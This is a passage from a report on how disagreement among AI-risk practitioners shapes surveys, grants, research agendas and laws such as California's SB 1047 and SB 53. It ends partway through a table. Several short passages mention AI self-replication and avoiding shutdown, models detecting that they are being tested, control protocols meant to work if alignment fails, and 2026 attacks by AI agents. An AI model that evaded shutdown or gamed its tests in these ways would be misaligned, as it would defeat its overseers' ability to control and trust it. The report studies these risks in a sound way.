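An experiment within the survey provides better evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on opinions. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute article seems unlikely to win over many sceptics, though years of study might still change minds.

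### What safety experts said would help

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. McLean also asked participants to imagine that the community had prevented a catastrophe and describe how.

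Eight participants thought technical solutions would help prevent a catastrophe, seven named regulation, and six wanted to spread a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Four thought that anything that improved society's understanding of the problem would help, and three wanted to slow development down. Two were unenthusiastic about regulation and one opposed a slowdown. McLean counted only the views that came up, so a participant who never mentioned regulation might have supported it.

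The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons, because the same person often described both a danger and a remedy. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent, but that of extreme and lasting inequality at around 5 per cent. Belrose therefore favoured openly released models, so that elites would not control AI. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more work on testing how models behave and less on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside them. Cotra thought testing might provide up to 85 per cent of what was needed, and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability. Holly Elmore distrusted attempts to make AI safe by gaining influence inside companies, and preferred to educate the public so that voters would press for laws.

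Belrose's choice depended on which harm was worst, Cotra's partly on timelines, and Elmore's on which actors to trust. These are their own explanations, and people may choose a remedy first and find reasons for it later. Elmore accused others in AI safety of this, saying they hoped for technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work.

Participants disagreed about what the community had done wrong. Nine complained that it relied too much on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped motivate their founders. Four thought some voices in AI safety were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought the community was too afraid of sensational language.

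Three participants said that advocating a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Belrose had argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to work with weak models and push other research into places with looser rules. Alex Turner also opposed a pause, but because he thought the threats used to justify it were baseless. A survey would count both as opponents, although it would take different evidence to change each one's mind. For example, a treaty that inspectors could enforce everywhere would address Belrose's concern about research moving to places with looser rules, but it would not address Turner's objection.

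The interviews probably understate support for a halt, because none of the people McLean approached at MIRI was available. Many participants criticised MIRI's work. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the disagreements were among people who broadly shared that concern.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate a question together and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk.

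Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11, who were concerned about AI, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. They were found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

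A sceptical group and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4.

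Each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Firmly held opinions are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

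### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

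The two would be 30.3 points apart if the answer were yes and 19.2 points apart if it were no. With a 22 per cent chance of yes, the expected gap is about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, and conclude that resolving the crux would close about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

A yes answer would thus widen the disagreement between this pair. Learning the answer would bring them closer on average only because the concerned participant would worry less if years passed without anyone finding such abilities. This gives practitioners a reason to doubt that a frightening demonstration would unite the field, though other pairs in the study would react differently.

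These movements are small partly for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later put it at 1 per cent or above. If they did, the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their present one. So a sceptic who expects their estimate to change very little isn't necessarily closed-minded.

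The participants were not very good at predicting their own reactions, either. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention. The group also changed its mind about how much it would matter if AI systems killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median member treated this as a strong warning sign, but after an hour, the median forecast of catastrophe given such incidents was lower than the group's original average. Anyone who asks practitioners for their cruxes in an interview or survey faces the same problem.

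### Where the two groups differed

The groups agreed about several long-term developments. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause severe harm, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within a thousand years. The median was 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

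One participant noticed that the groups estimated the risk of human extinction in opposite ways. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 30 per cent chance, the risk is about 0.2 per cent. The concerned group listed the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each with an 80 per cent chance, the risk is about 67 per cent. Debating any single step will not settle which list to start from.

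The sceptics also put less trust in arguments that no experiment had tested. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought they were right, because an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably weak. This reasoning is less persuasive because that record came from shorter-term questions. In one large contest, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and success at such questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100.

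Neither group gave much weight to the other's experts. Concerned participants said they would learn a lot if several well-known alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, but for the median sceptic this would make no difference. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply planning to follow them.

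How much this matters for an intervention depends on the intervention's downsides. One sceptic said that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high". That is reasonable for incident reporting, but not for a long halt. On the earlier estimate of the deaths that delay would cause, a twenty-year halt is justified only if it reduces the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent could believe that a halt would achieve this, but a reduction that large is impossible if the risk is only 1 per cent. At the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12 per cent, even a one-year delay would not be justified, because it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4 points.

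### Policies that rival forecasters both accept

In July 2025, participants in a two-day workshop looked for strong disagreements about the next few years between forecasters who expect AI to transform the world soon and those who do not. To their surprise, they found none. The discussion led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published that November in the magazine Asterisk. Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027* were among the co-writers.

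Both sides accepted these policies:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, and also develop ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment remains unsolved.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models during and after training.
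- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger protection.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models.
- Governments should generally help AI spread through the economy, though not force it into everything.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret gains in capability, and companies should quickly publish information about trends and safety incidents.

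Their remaining disagreements were mostly about what happens later. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and people will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
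| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Limits such as a lack of real-world data prevent a leap to superintelligence |
| When will AI reliably do simple everyday tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| How close are test scores to usefulness at work? | There is a gap, but some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | The gap is large, and high scores need not mean that AI can do the job |
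| Will other controls work if alignment fails? | Yes for weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

People with very different forecasts can evidently support the same audit law. But most of these policies resemble those that nearly everyone in the expert surveys approved of, and the writers did not have to rank them. The writers also left out the most restrictive proposals, such as a halt or the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor object to. The essay is therefore better evidence that they agree on a minimum set of policies than that they share priorities.

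The last row of the table shows how a forecast can affect priorities. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect more from other controls. Both sides want research on alignment and on other controls, but a funder who shared Kokotajlo's forecast would have more reason to spend the next million dollars on alignment.

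Evidence about automated AI research could help settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei's view that this has begun therefore counts somewhat against them, though AI may speed up research while people still do the parts it cannot.

### Which causes have support

The best-supported explanation is that experts differ in their long-term forecasts, especially about how quickly AI will overtake people and what goals it will have. Forecasts for the next few years explain much less. They left most of the gap unexplained in the adversarial collaboration, and workshop participants disagreed little about them. These results concern people on opposite sides of the debate about risk, but most practitioners who argue over a treaty or a state law would have belonged to the concerned group,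 whose starting forecasts ranged from 4 to 65 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that trust in institutions matters. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the median concerned participant. Possible reasons for not deploying it included high cost as well as coordinated decisions to hold it back, so the difference does not measure trust alone. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that the AI safety community had long neglected policy partly because many of its members mistrusted governments. That is plausible, but it is one participant's explanation, and none of these studies compared people's trust in government with the interventions they preferred.

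Claims that experts differ in values mostly rest on assertion rather than data. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates moral premises from definitional, factual and causal ones. The larger studies did not build this distinction into their questions. Field came closest by asking whether some AIs, now or in future, may deserve moral concern for their own sake. Field reports similar support across professions, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 out of 5, about a point more than academics or people in industry. The sample included so few safety researchers that this only hints at a difference. The question also did not cover the values most likely to divide practitioners, such as how to weigh future generations against people who would die waiting for new medicines.

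Opinions differ by professional background. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more inclined than academics or people in industry to think that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40 and 2.29). But people who expect AGI soon may choose to work on safety for that reason. The adversarial collaboration also cannot show whether people's work shapes their views or their views shape their choice of work, because its organisers chose participants partly for their views on risk. Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether personality played a part, since the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, but they did not test anyone's personality. To find out whether a profession changes people's minds, researchers would need to question them before they entered it and again some years later.

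## How disagreement shapes grants, research and careers

Funders provide the clearest evidence of how disagreement changes what practitioners do, because they have to explain their choices to applicants and sometimes publish grant amounts. There is less evidence about research, and even less about careers.

### Grants that keep options open

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began making AI governance grants in about 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work, struggled to spend the money as quickly as the foundation wanted. Few people shared its concern for the long-term future, and fewer still had the right skills. Muehlhauser also did not know which intermediate goals would help. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues, who reached very little consensus about which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether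 slower AI progress would reduce the risk.

Faced with this uncertainty, the foundation tended to fund four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing
- work towards the few goals it already considered clearly worthwhile, such as some alignment research
- scholarships, career advice and professional networks
- training and advice for people who might later influence how AI development goes

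Scholarships and training suit a funder who does not know which goal is best, because recipients can decide later. Suppose a campaign for a law has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 2 units. The same money could train an analyst who would find out whether the law is good and campaign only if it is, but who would achieve half as much. Training the analyst therefore has a 60 per cent chance of doing 5 units of good, for an expected value of 3 units. The campaign becomes the better grant if the funder is more than two thirds sure that the law would do good, or if there is more than a one in three chance that transformative AI will arrive before the analyst is ready.

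Useful research on goals was harder to obtain through grants. Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had worked on the question for years without clearly making much progress. One reader was surprised by this because they had seen hardly any lists of possible goals or scenario exercises, and they thought the work was neglected and fairly tractable. Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey later provided a list of possible goals but did not produce agreement on them.

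The foundation still pays for this kind of research. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for work that would improve "strategic clarity". It invited proposals on technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The foundation expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, who also disagree with one another on many points. But it excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Applicants could therefore challenge its view of remedies much more easily than its view of which harms matter.

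After closing the call, the foundation moved staff time towards finding and filling gaps itself. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes how staff identify a gap, look for someone who could fill it, and persuade that person to start an organisation. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one team did more of this as its timelines shortened, because it had not received good applications for many of the gaps. The projects it wanted included a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised auditors.

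In this documented case, a contested belief changed what a funder does, though it was not the only cause. A foundation that expects to give away more than $1 billion in a year would probably run short of good applications whatever its AI timelines. The change may also make disagreement inside the foundation matter more, because a search for founders starts from the staff's own idea of what is missing, while an open call lets outsiders propose remedies the staff had not considered.

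Coefficient Giving still funds slower work. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists technical research, governance and capacity building among the areas the foundation's AI programme funds in 2026. In effect, the foundation has kept its older bet on people and added one on advanced AI arriving early.

### Giving each evaluator a share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not need its evaluators to agree, because it lets each of them direct part of the money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* names five people who developed the method, including Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor. It works roughly as follows:

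1. The funders choose between four and twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders.
2. For each organisation they assess, evaluators estimate how much good the first dollar would do and how much money the organisation could usefully spend. They also choose the shape of the curve between these points, which shows how the value of each further dollar falls.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications, especially where they disagree in ways that could change a grant, and revise their curves.
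4. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder values letting each one direct a further dollar.
5. A computer program divides the budget in small steps, which in 2021 were $1,000 each. At each step, it assigns the money to the evaluator whom the funder currently values most, and then to the organisation where that evaluator thinks it would do most good. An organisation that has just received money moves down everyone's curves.
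6. The funders make any final adjustments and decide whether to follow the recommendations.

A hypothetical funder has $160,000 and trusts two evaluators, Farid and Greta, equally, so each directs $80,000. Farid is enthusiastic about a treaty campaign and sees no value in an auditing group. Greta has the opposite view, and both moderately like a training programme. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount shown.

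| | Farid's value for the first dollar | Greta's value for the first dollar | Amount at which more money is useless | Grant if each evaluator directs half | Grant if the funder averages their curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty campaign | 10 | 0 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Auditing group | 0 | 10 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Training programme | 6 | 6 | $240,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

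Once Farid has given the campaign $80,000, another dollar there is worth 6 to him, the same as the training programme's first dollar. He has no money left, so the programme gets nothing. Greta does the same with the auditing group. If the funder averages their curves instead, the first dollar is worth 5 at the campaign and the auditing group but 6 at the training programme, so the programme gets half the budget.

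Farid and Greta would both prefer the averaged result. Its total value on Farid's curves is about 19 per cent higher than that of the result without averaging, because it moves money from an auditing group he thinks useless to a training programme he likes. The same is true for Greta. Separate budgets can neglect a project that everyone quite likes. The problem shrinks when there is more money to give. With $320,000, Farid and Greta would give the training programme $80,000 between them even without averaging.

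A funder might still have good reasons to keep the budgets separate. Plain averaging rewards exaggeration. If Greta multiplied all her values by ten, averaging would give the treaty campaign nothing. With separate budgets, the same change would have no effect, because only her comparisons between organisations matter. Averaging can also penalise an organisation for being unfamiliar, since a zero may mean that an evaluator never studied the application. But separate budgets could tempt Farid to leave the training programme to Greta in the hope of spending more on his favourite.

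### A real comparison with averaging

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried both methods in the same round. Twelve evaluators worked on three panels, a six-member main panel and smaller ones focused on fairness and freedom. The fund also created a simulated evaluator by averaging everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the round produced $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which the simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million.

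| | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI got nearly all its money from the freedom panel and none from the average, while FAR AI, a research group, got most of its money from the average. This suggests the choice of method made a large difference, but does not show what averaging alone would have done. The simulated evaluator was spending alongside the others, so it may have left MIRI out partly because the freedom panel was already giving it so much. Two of the main panel's members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run MIRI, and in earlier rounds the fund did not let evaluators fund organisations where they had a conflict of interest.

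About a third of the 88 recipients listed got all their money from a single panel. The fund says its method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. But averaging would not necessarily have prevented controversial grants. At least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation to give Ovelle Bio $667,000, yet $108,000 of that sum came from the simulated average.

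The panels' influence also depended on the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the fund introduced the two smaller panels, on freedom and fairness, in 2024 because it considers both values crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing. Although each panel had three evaluators and an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million in 2025, the freedom panel directed $13.99 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million. Tallinn may have valued the freedom panel's judgment more, or the fairness panel may have found fewer projects it liked.

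### A research agenda without a ranking

More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update a shared list of priorities for technical AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, government officials, and a member of the campaign group ControlAI. The resulting Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), covers four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient.

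Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but they also say that contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. As in the expert surveys, people can approve of every item and still rank them differently. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds to capture points of broad consensus, so contributors could object to an item but never had to choose between two they supported.

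The list therefore covers very different fears. It includes filters to keep child abuse images out of training data, screening of DNA orders, and safety tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A researcher who fears an AI takeover and one who works on child safety could both support the whole list without changing the projects they had already planned.

The list may be more useful for finding projects that rivals can cooperate on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of shared incident reporting, which they compare to aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Chinese and American companies might each gain from such a system without giving away a commercial advantage, and they would not need to agree on how dangerous AI is.

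The agenda changes as evidence arrives. Its 2026 edition made resilience a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The agenda does not cover policy research, so it leaves out the choice between a treaty and a state law. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that a lack of research is the main obstacle, because researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents. They hope the agenda will inform research funding, but there is no evidence yet that it has redirected any money.

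### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety research, which focuses on control and catastrophic risk, has developed largely separately from AI ethics research, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation by studying who writes papers together.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers.

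Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, either safety or ethics. Their figures imply that about 51 per cent would have been if authors had chosen partners at random, so the separation is substantial. But the exact number depends on how they classified people, because just over half of the authors had records that combined safety and ethics terms. They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively in one field, which cannot be quite right. A joint paper counts towards both authors' records, so someone with only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. The calculation must therefore have assigned authors with mixed records to one field or the other.

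The method also creates some of the separation it measures, because it uses people's joint papers to help assign them to fields. Two people who write together are therefore more likely to be placed in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. The figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Their stronger evidence is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of authors from different fields are linked by a chain of five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

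None of this shows that disagreement caused the separation. People with different training who work in different departments and attend different conferences would rarely write together even if they agreed about everything. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The study leaves out policy reports and papers that appeared only online, so it provides little evidence about governance practitioners outside universities.

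### Career advice and the jobs on offer

Career advice depends on assumptions about when the important decisions will come and who will make them. In 2021, Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and credibility over many years, partly because nobody knew which goals to pursue. They could act from influential positions once the right goals became clearer. He guessed that a critical period for AI would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. He expected many of the most important decisions to come from officials in the United States, China and a few other places, from leading AI companies, and perhaps from a few chip firms.

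Someone who followed this advice at the time could have had five years of government experience by 2026. A graduate who starts now might have as much by 2031, but that is useful only if important decisions remain to be made by then. Levin's prospective master's student faced the same problem. The advice also depends on a belief about leverage, since someone who thinks politicians respond mainly to angry voters would do better to join a campaign than a ministry.

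The jobs on offer in 2026 reflect a greater sense of urgency. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes a search for people to fill the most important gaps as quickly as possible. In July, Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers in Washington for a new public policy team led by Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress. An experienced official who agrees that the gaps are urgent might leave government to start an auditing group. One who expects transformative AI in the 2040s might do more good by staying and seeking promotion.

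The foundation offers newcomers money both for acting now and for preparing to act later. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing on an effective altruism website, describes another of the foundation's programmes as a way to build skills, career capital and professional networks.

Disagreement between evaluators also affects who pays for training. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, only the freedom panel funded AI Safety Camp, which received $200,000, and only the main panel funded MATS, which trains researchers and received $289,000. With different evaluators, one of these programmes might have received nothing from the fund. It might still have found the money elsewhere, so the effect on the number of training places is unknown. It is also unknown how many people have changed careers because a funder changed its timelines.

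### When variety helps

A funder who is unsure which strategy is right can support several. One version of this idea, worldview diversification, means dividing money among plausible sets of beliefs and values. Another, hits-based giving, means accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed enough to make up for the rest.

The case for dividing money between strategies depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has $100 million and two possible strategies, only one of which will work. The first $50 million spent on the right one removes 3 percentage points of risk, and the next $50 million removes 1 more. Splitting the money evenly removes 3 points whichever strategy is right. Spending it all on the favourite removes either 4 points or none, so the funder should do this only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the favourite is the right one.

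Concentrating money works better than spreading it when projects achieve nothing until they are large. If a treaty campaign needs $100 million before any government takes notice, giving it only $50 million wastes the money. Many small grants may therefore be a poor hedge, even if they make a portfolio look varied.

Variety also helps less if the projects work against each other. The 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI and $548,000 for METR. MIRI wants companies to stop development, whereas Amodei wants embedded evaluators from groups like METR so that development can continue more safely. The grants could partly cancel out if good evaluations reassured politicians who might otherwise support a halt. They could also reinforce each other, since a halt would need credible evidence of danger and people who know how to inspect a laboratory. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured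 either.

Disagreement may also lead to duplicated work. Safety researchers study how to interpret a model's inner workings, and ethics researchers study how to make its decisions transparent to the people they affect. Roytburg and Miller point out that both are trying to understand opaque systems. Teams that do not read each other's work may solve the same problem twice, although Roytburg and Miller did not count such cases. Some repetition is worth funding because a second auditor may notice what the first missed, but a second group that gives the same briefing to the same senator adds much less.

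Disagreement can also help a field correct its mistakes by keeping alive an idea that most people wrongly reject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method makes this possible, and the 2025 grants show that it does fund minority views. The best evidence that such a view was right would be a project that most evaluators rejected, one of them funded, and the others later wished they had supported. The fund has not published a comparison of evaluators' original and later judgments.

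### The pull towards uncontroversial projects

People who disagree about what matters most can still agree on what seems harmless. The Singapore list and Muehlhauser's early grants for scholarships both show this, though neither proves that better projects were passed over. A scholarship may have been the best grant available to a funder who did not know which laws to support.

A grantmaking method designed to reward enthusiasm can still favour safe choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $9.6 million in one of its 2021 rounds, and one evaluator thought this was too much for the number of projects they knew to be good. An organisation could get funding without exciting anyone, because an evaluator only had to think that funding it was better than leaving the money unspent. In this evaluator's view, applicants did best if they had a familiar account of how they would do good,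 knew the right people, and avoided anything that made evaluators uncomfortable.

This is one person's account of one round, but it fits the invented example, where the training programme that nobody loved got money once the budget doubled. More money might not help a strange proposal from an unknown applicant as much, because somebody has to spend time working out whether it is brilliant or harmful, and the largest funder in the field says staff time is what it lacks most.

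## How disagreement has shaped campaigns and laws

A funder can pay for rival strategies at once, but a legislature has to vote on a single text and a campaign needs one main demand. Practitioners therefore argue about priorities most openly when someone publishes an open letter or drafts a bill.

### The 2023 pause letter and its critics

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay about the quarrel that followed. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also asked for audits, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI.

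Critics replied within days. The letter had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their products do.

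These demands overlapped considerably, and someone who wanted companies to be liable for harm could have found allies on both sides. The essay suggests that the two sides differed mainly in how likely they thought AI was to escape human control. People who think this will eventually happen have a reason to stop training larger models, while those who consider the chance negligible will see a pause as protection against an imaginary danger and may suspect that talk of it helps companies advertise how powerful their products are. The essay also warns that both camps are caricatures, because many people hold some views from each.

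No frontier developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started a rival AI company that year. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

The critics probably had little to do with this failure. Even if every critic had signed, the companies would still have had a lot of money at stake, nobody could have checked whether a rival had really stopped, and no government would have had the legal power to order a halt. The quarrel may have done more damage afterwards by making people in each camp less willing to join the other's campaigns for shared goals, though nobody has measured this effect.

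### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics made the more specific charge that talk of existential risk diverts attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge on the public. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

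Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They worried more about these harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments were large enough for this to be informative. If Hoes and Gilardi divided people evenly into four groups in each experiment, each group had 900 members, and comparing two groups would usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Field's much smaller experiment on machine learning researchers could have missed an effect several times larger.

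In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says readers should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't quite support that, since they measured reactions to a few headlines rather than to months of news coverage.

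Hoes and Gilardi's results are also weak evidence about practitioners, because people can worry about a new risk without worrying less about others, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days. A committee might hold ten hearings a year on AI, six on discrimination and four on fraud. If it responds to public alarm about catastrophe by adding five more, the older subjects lose nothing. If it can hold only ten and gives three to catastrophe, the older subjects lose three hearings. The results are compatible with either outcome.

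Similarly, funding one kind of work does not always take money from another. Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so a researcher studying biased hiring software did not lose that money to someone studying AI takeover. A university with one vacant post, or a regulator with twenty inspectors, does have to choose between priorities. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data show that safety and ethics researchers rarely write together, but not whether either group takes the other's funding.

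The main laws and orders that followed the letter covered both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act, completed in 2024, has rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and separate rules for the most capable general models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both civil rights and large training runs. This is some evidence against the charge of distraction, but the European Commission had proposed the hiring rules two years before the letter, and removing them from a draft would have been harder than leaving them out from the start.

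The critics' subjects may also be useful to people who want a pause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public campaigning because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about employment, relationships and mental health. The paper predates the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, which gave campaigners a real event to talk about.

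### From liability to transparency in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with several of California's Democrats in Congress. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

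The two sides disagreed about whether anyone yet knew what a careful developer would do. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and left courts to work out the details after something went wrong, which is roughly how Wentworth hoped liability would work. Opponents argued that developers cannot foresee everything other people will do with a model. They added that developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so fear of lawsuits might end open releases.

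Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people use them, so it would not cover a small model used in a hospital or power station. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside verification. Wiener used much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

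| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
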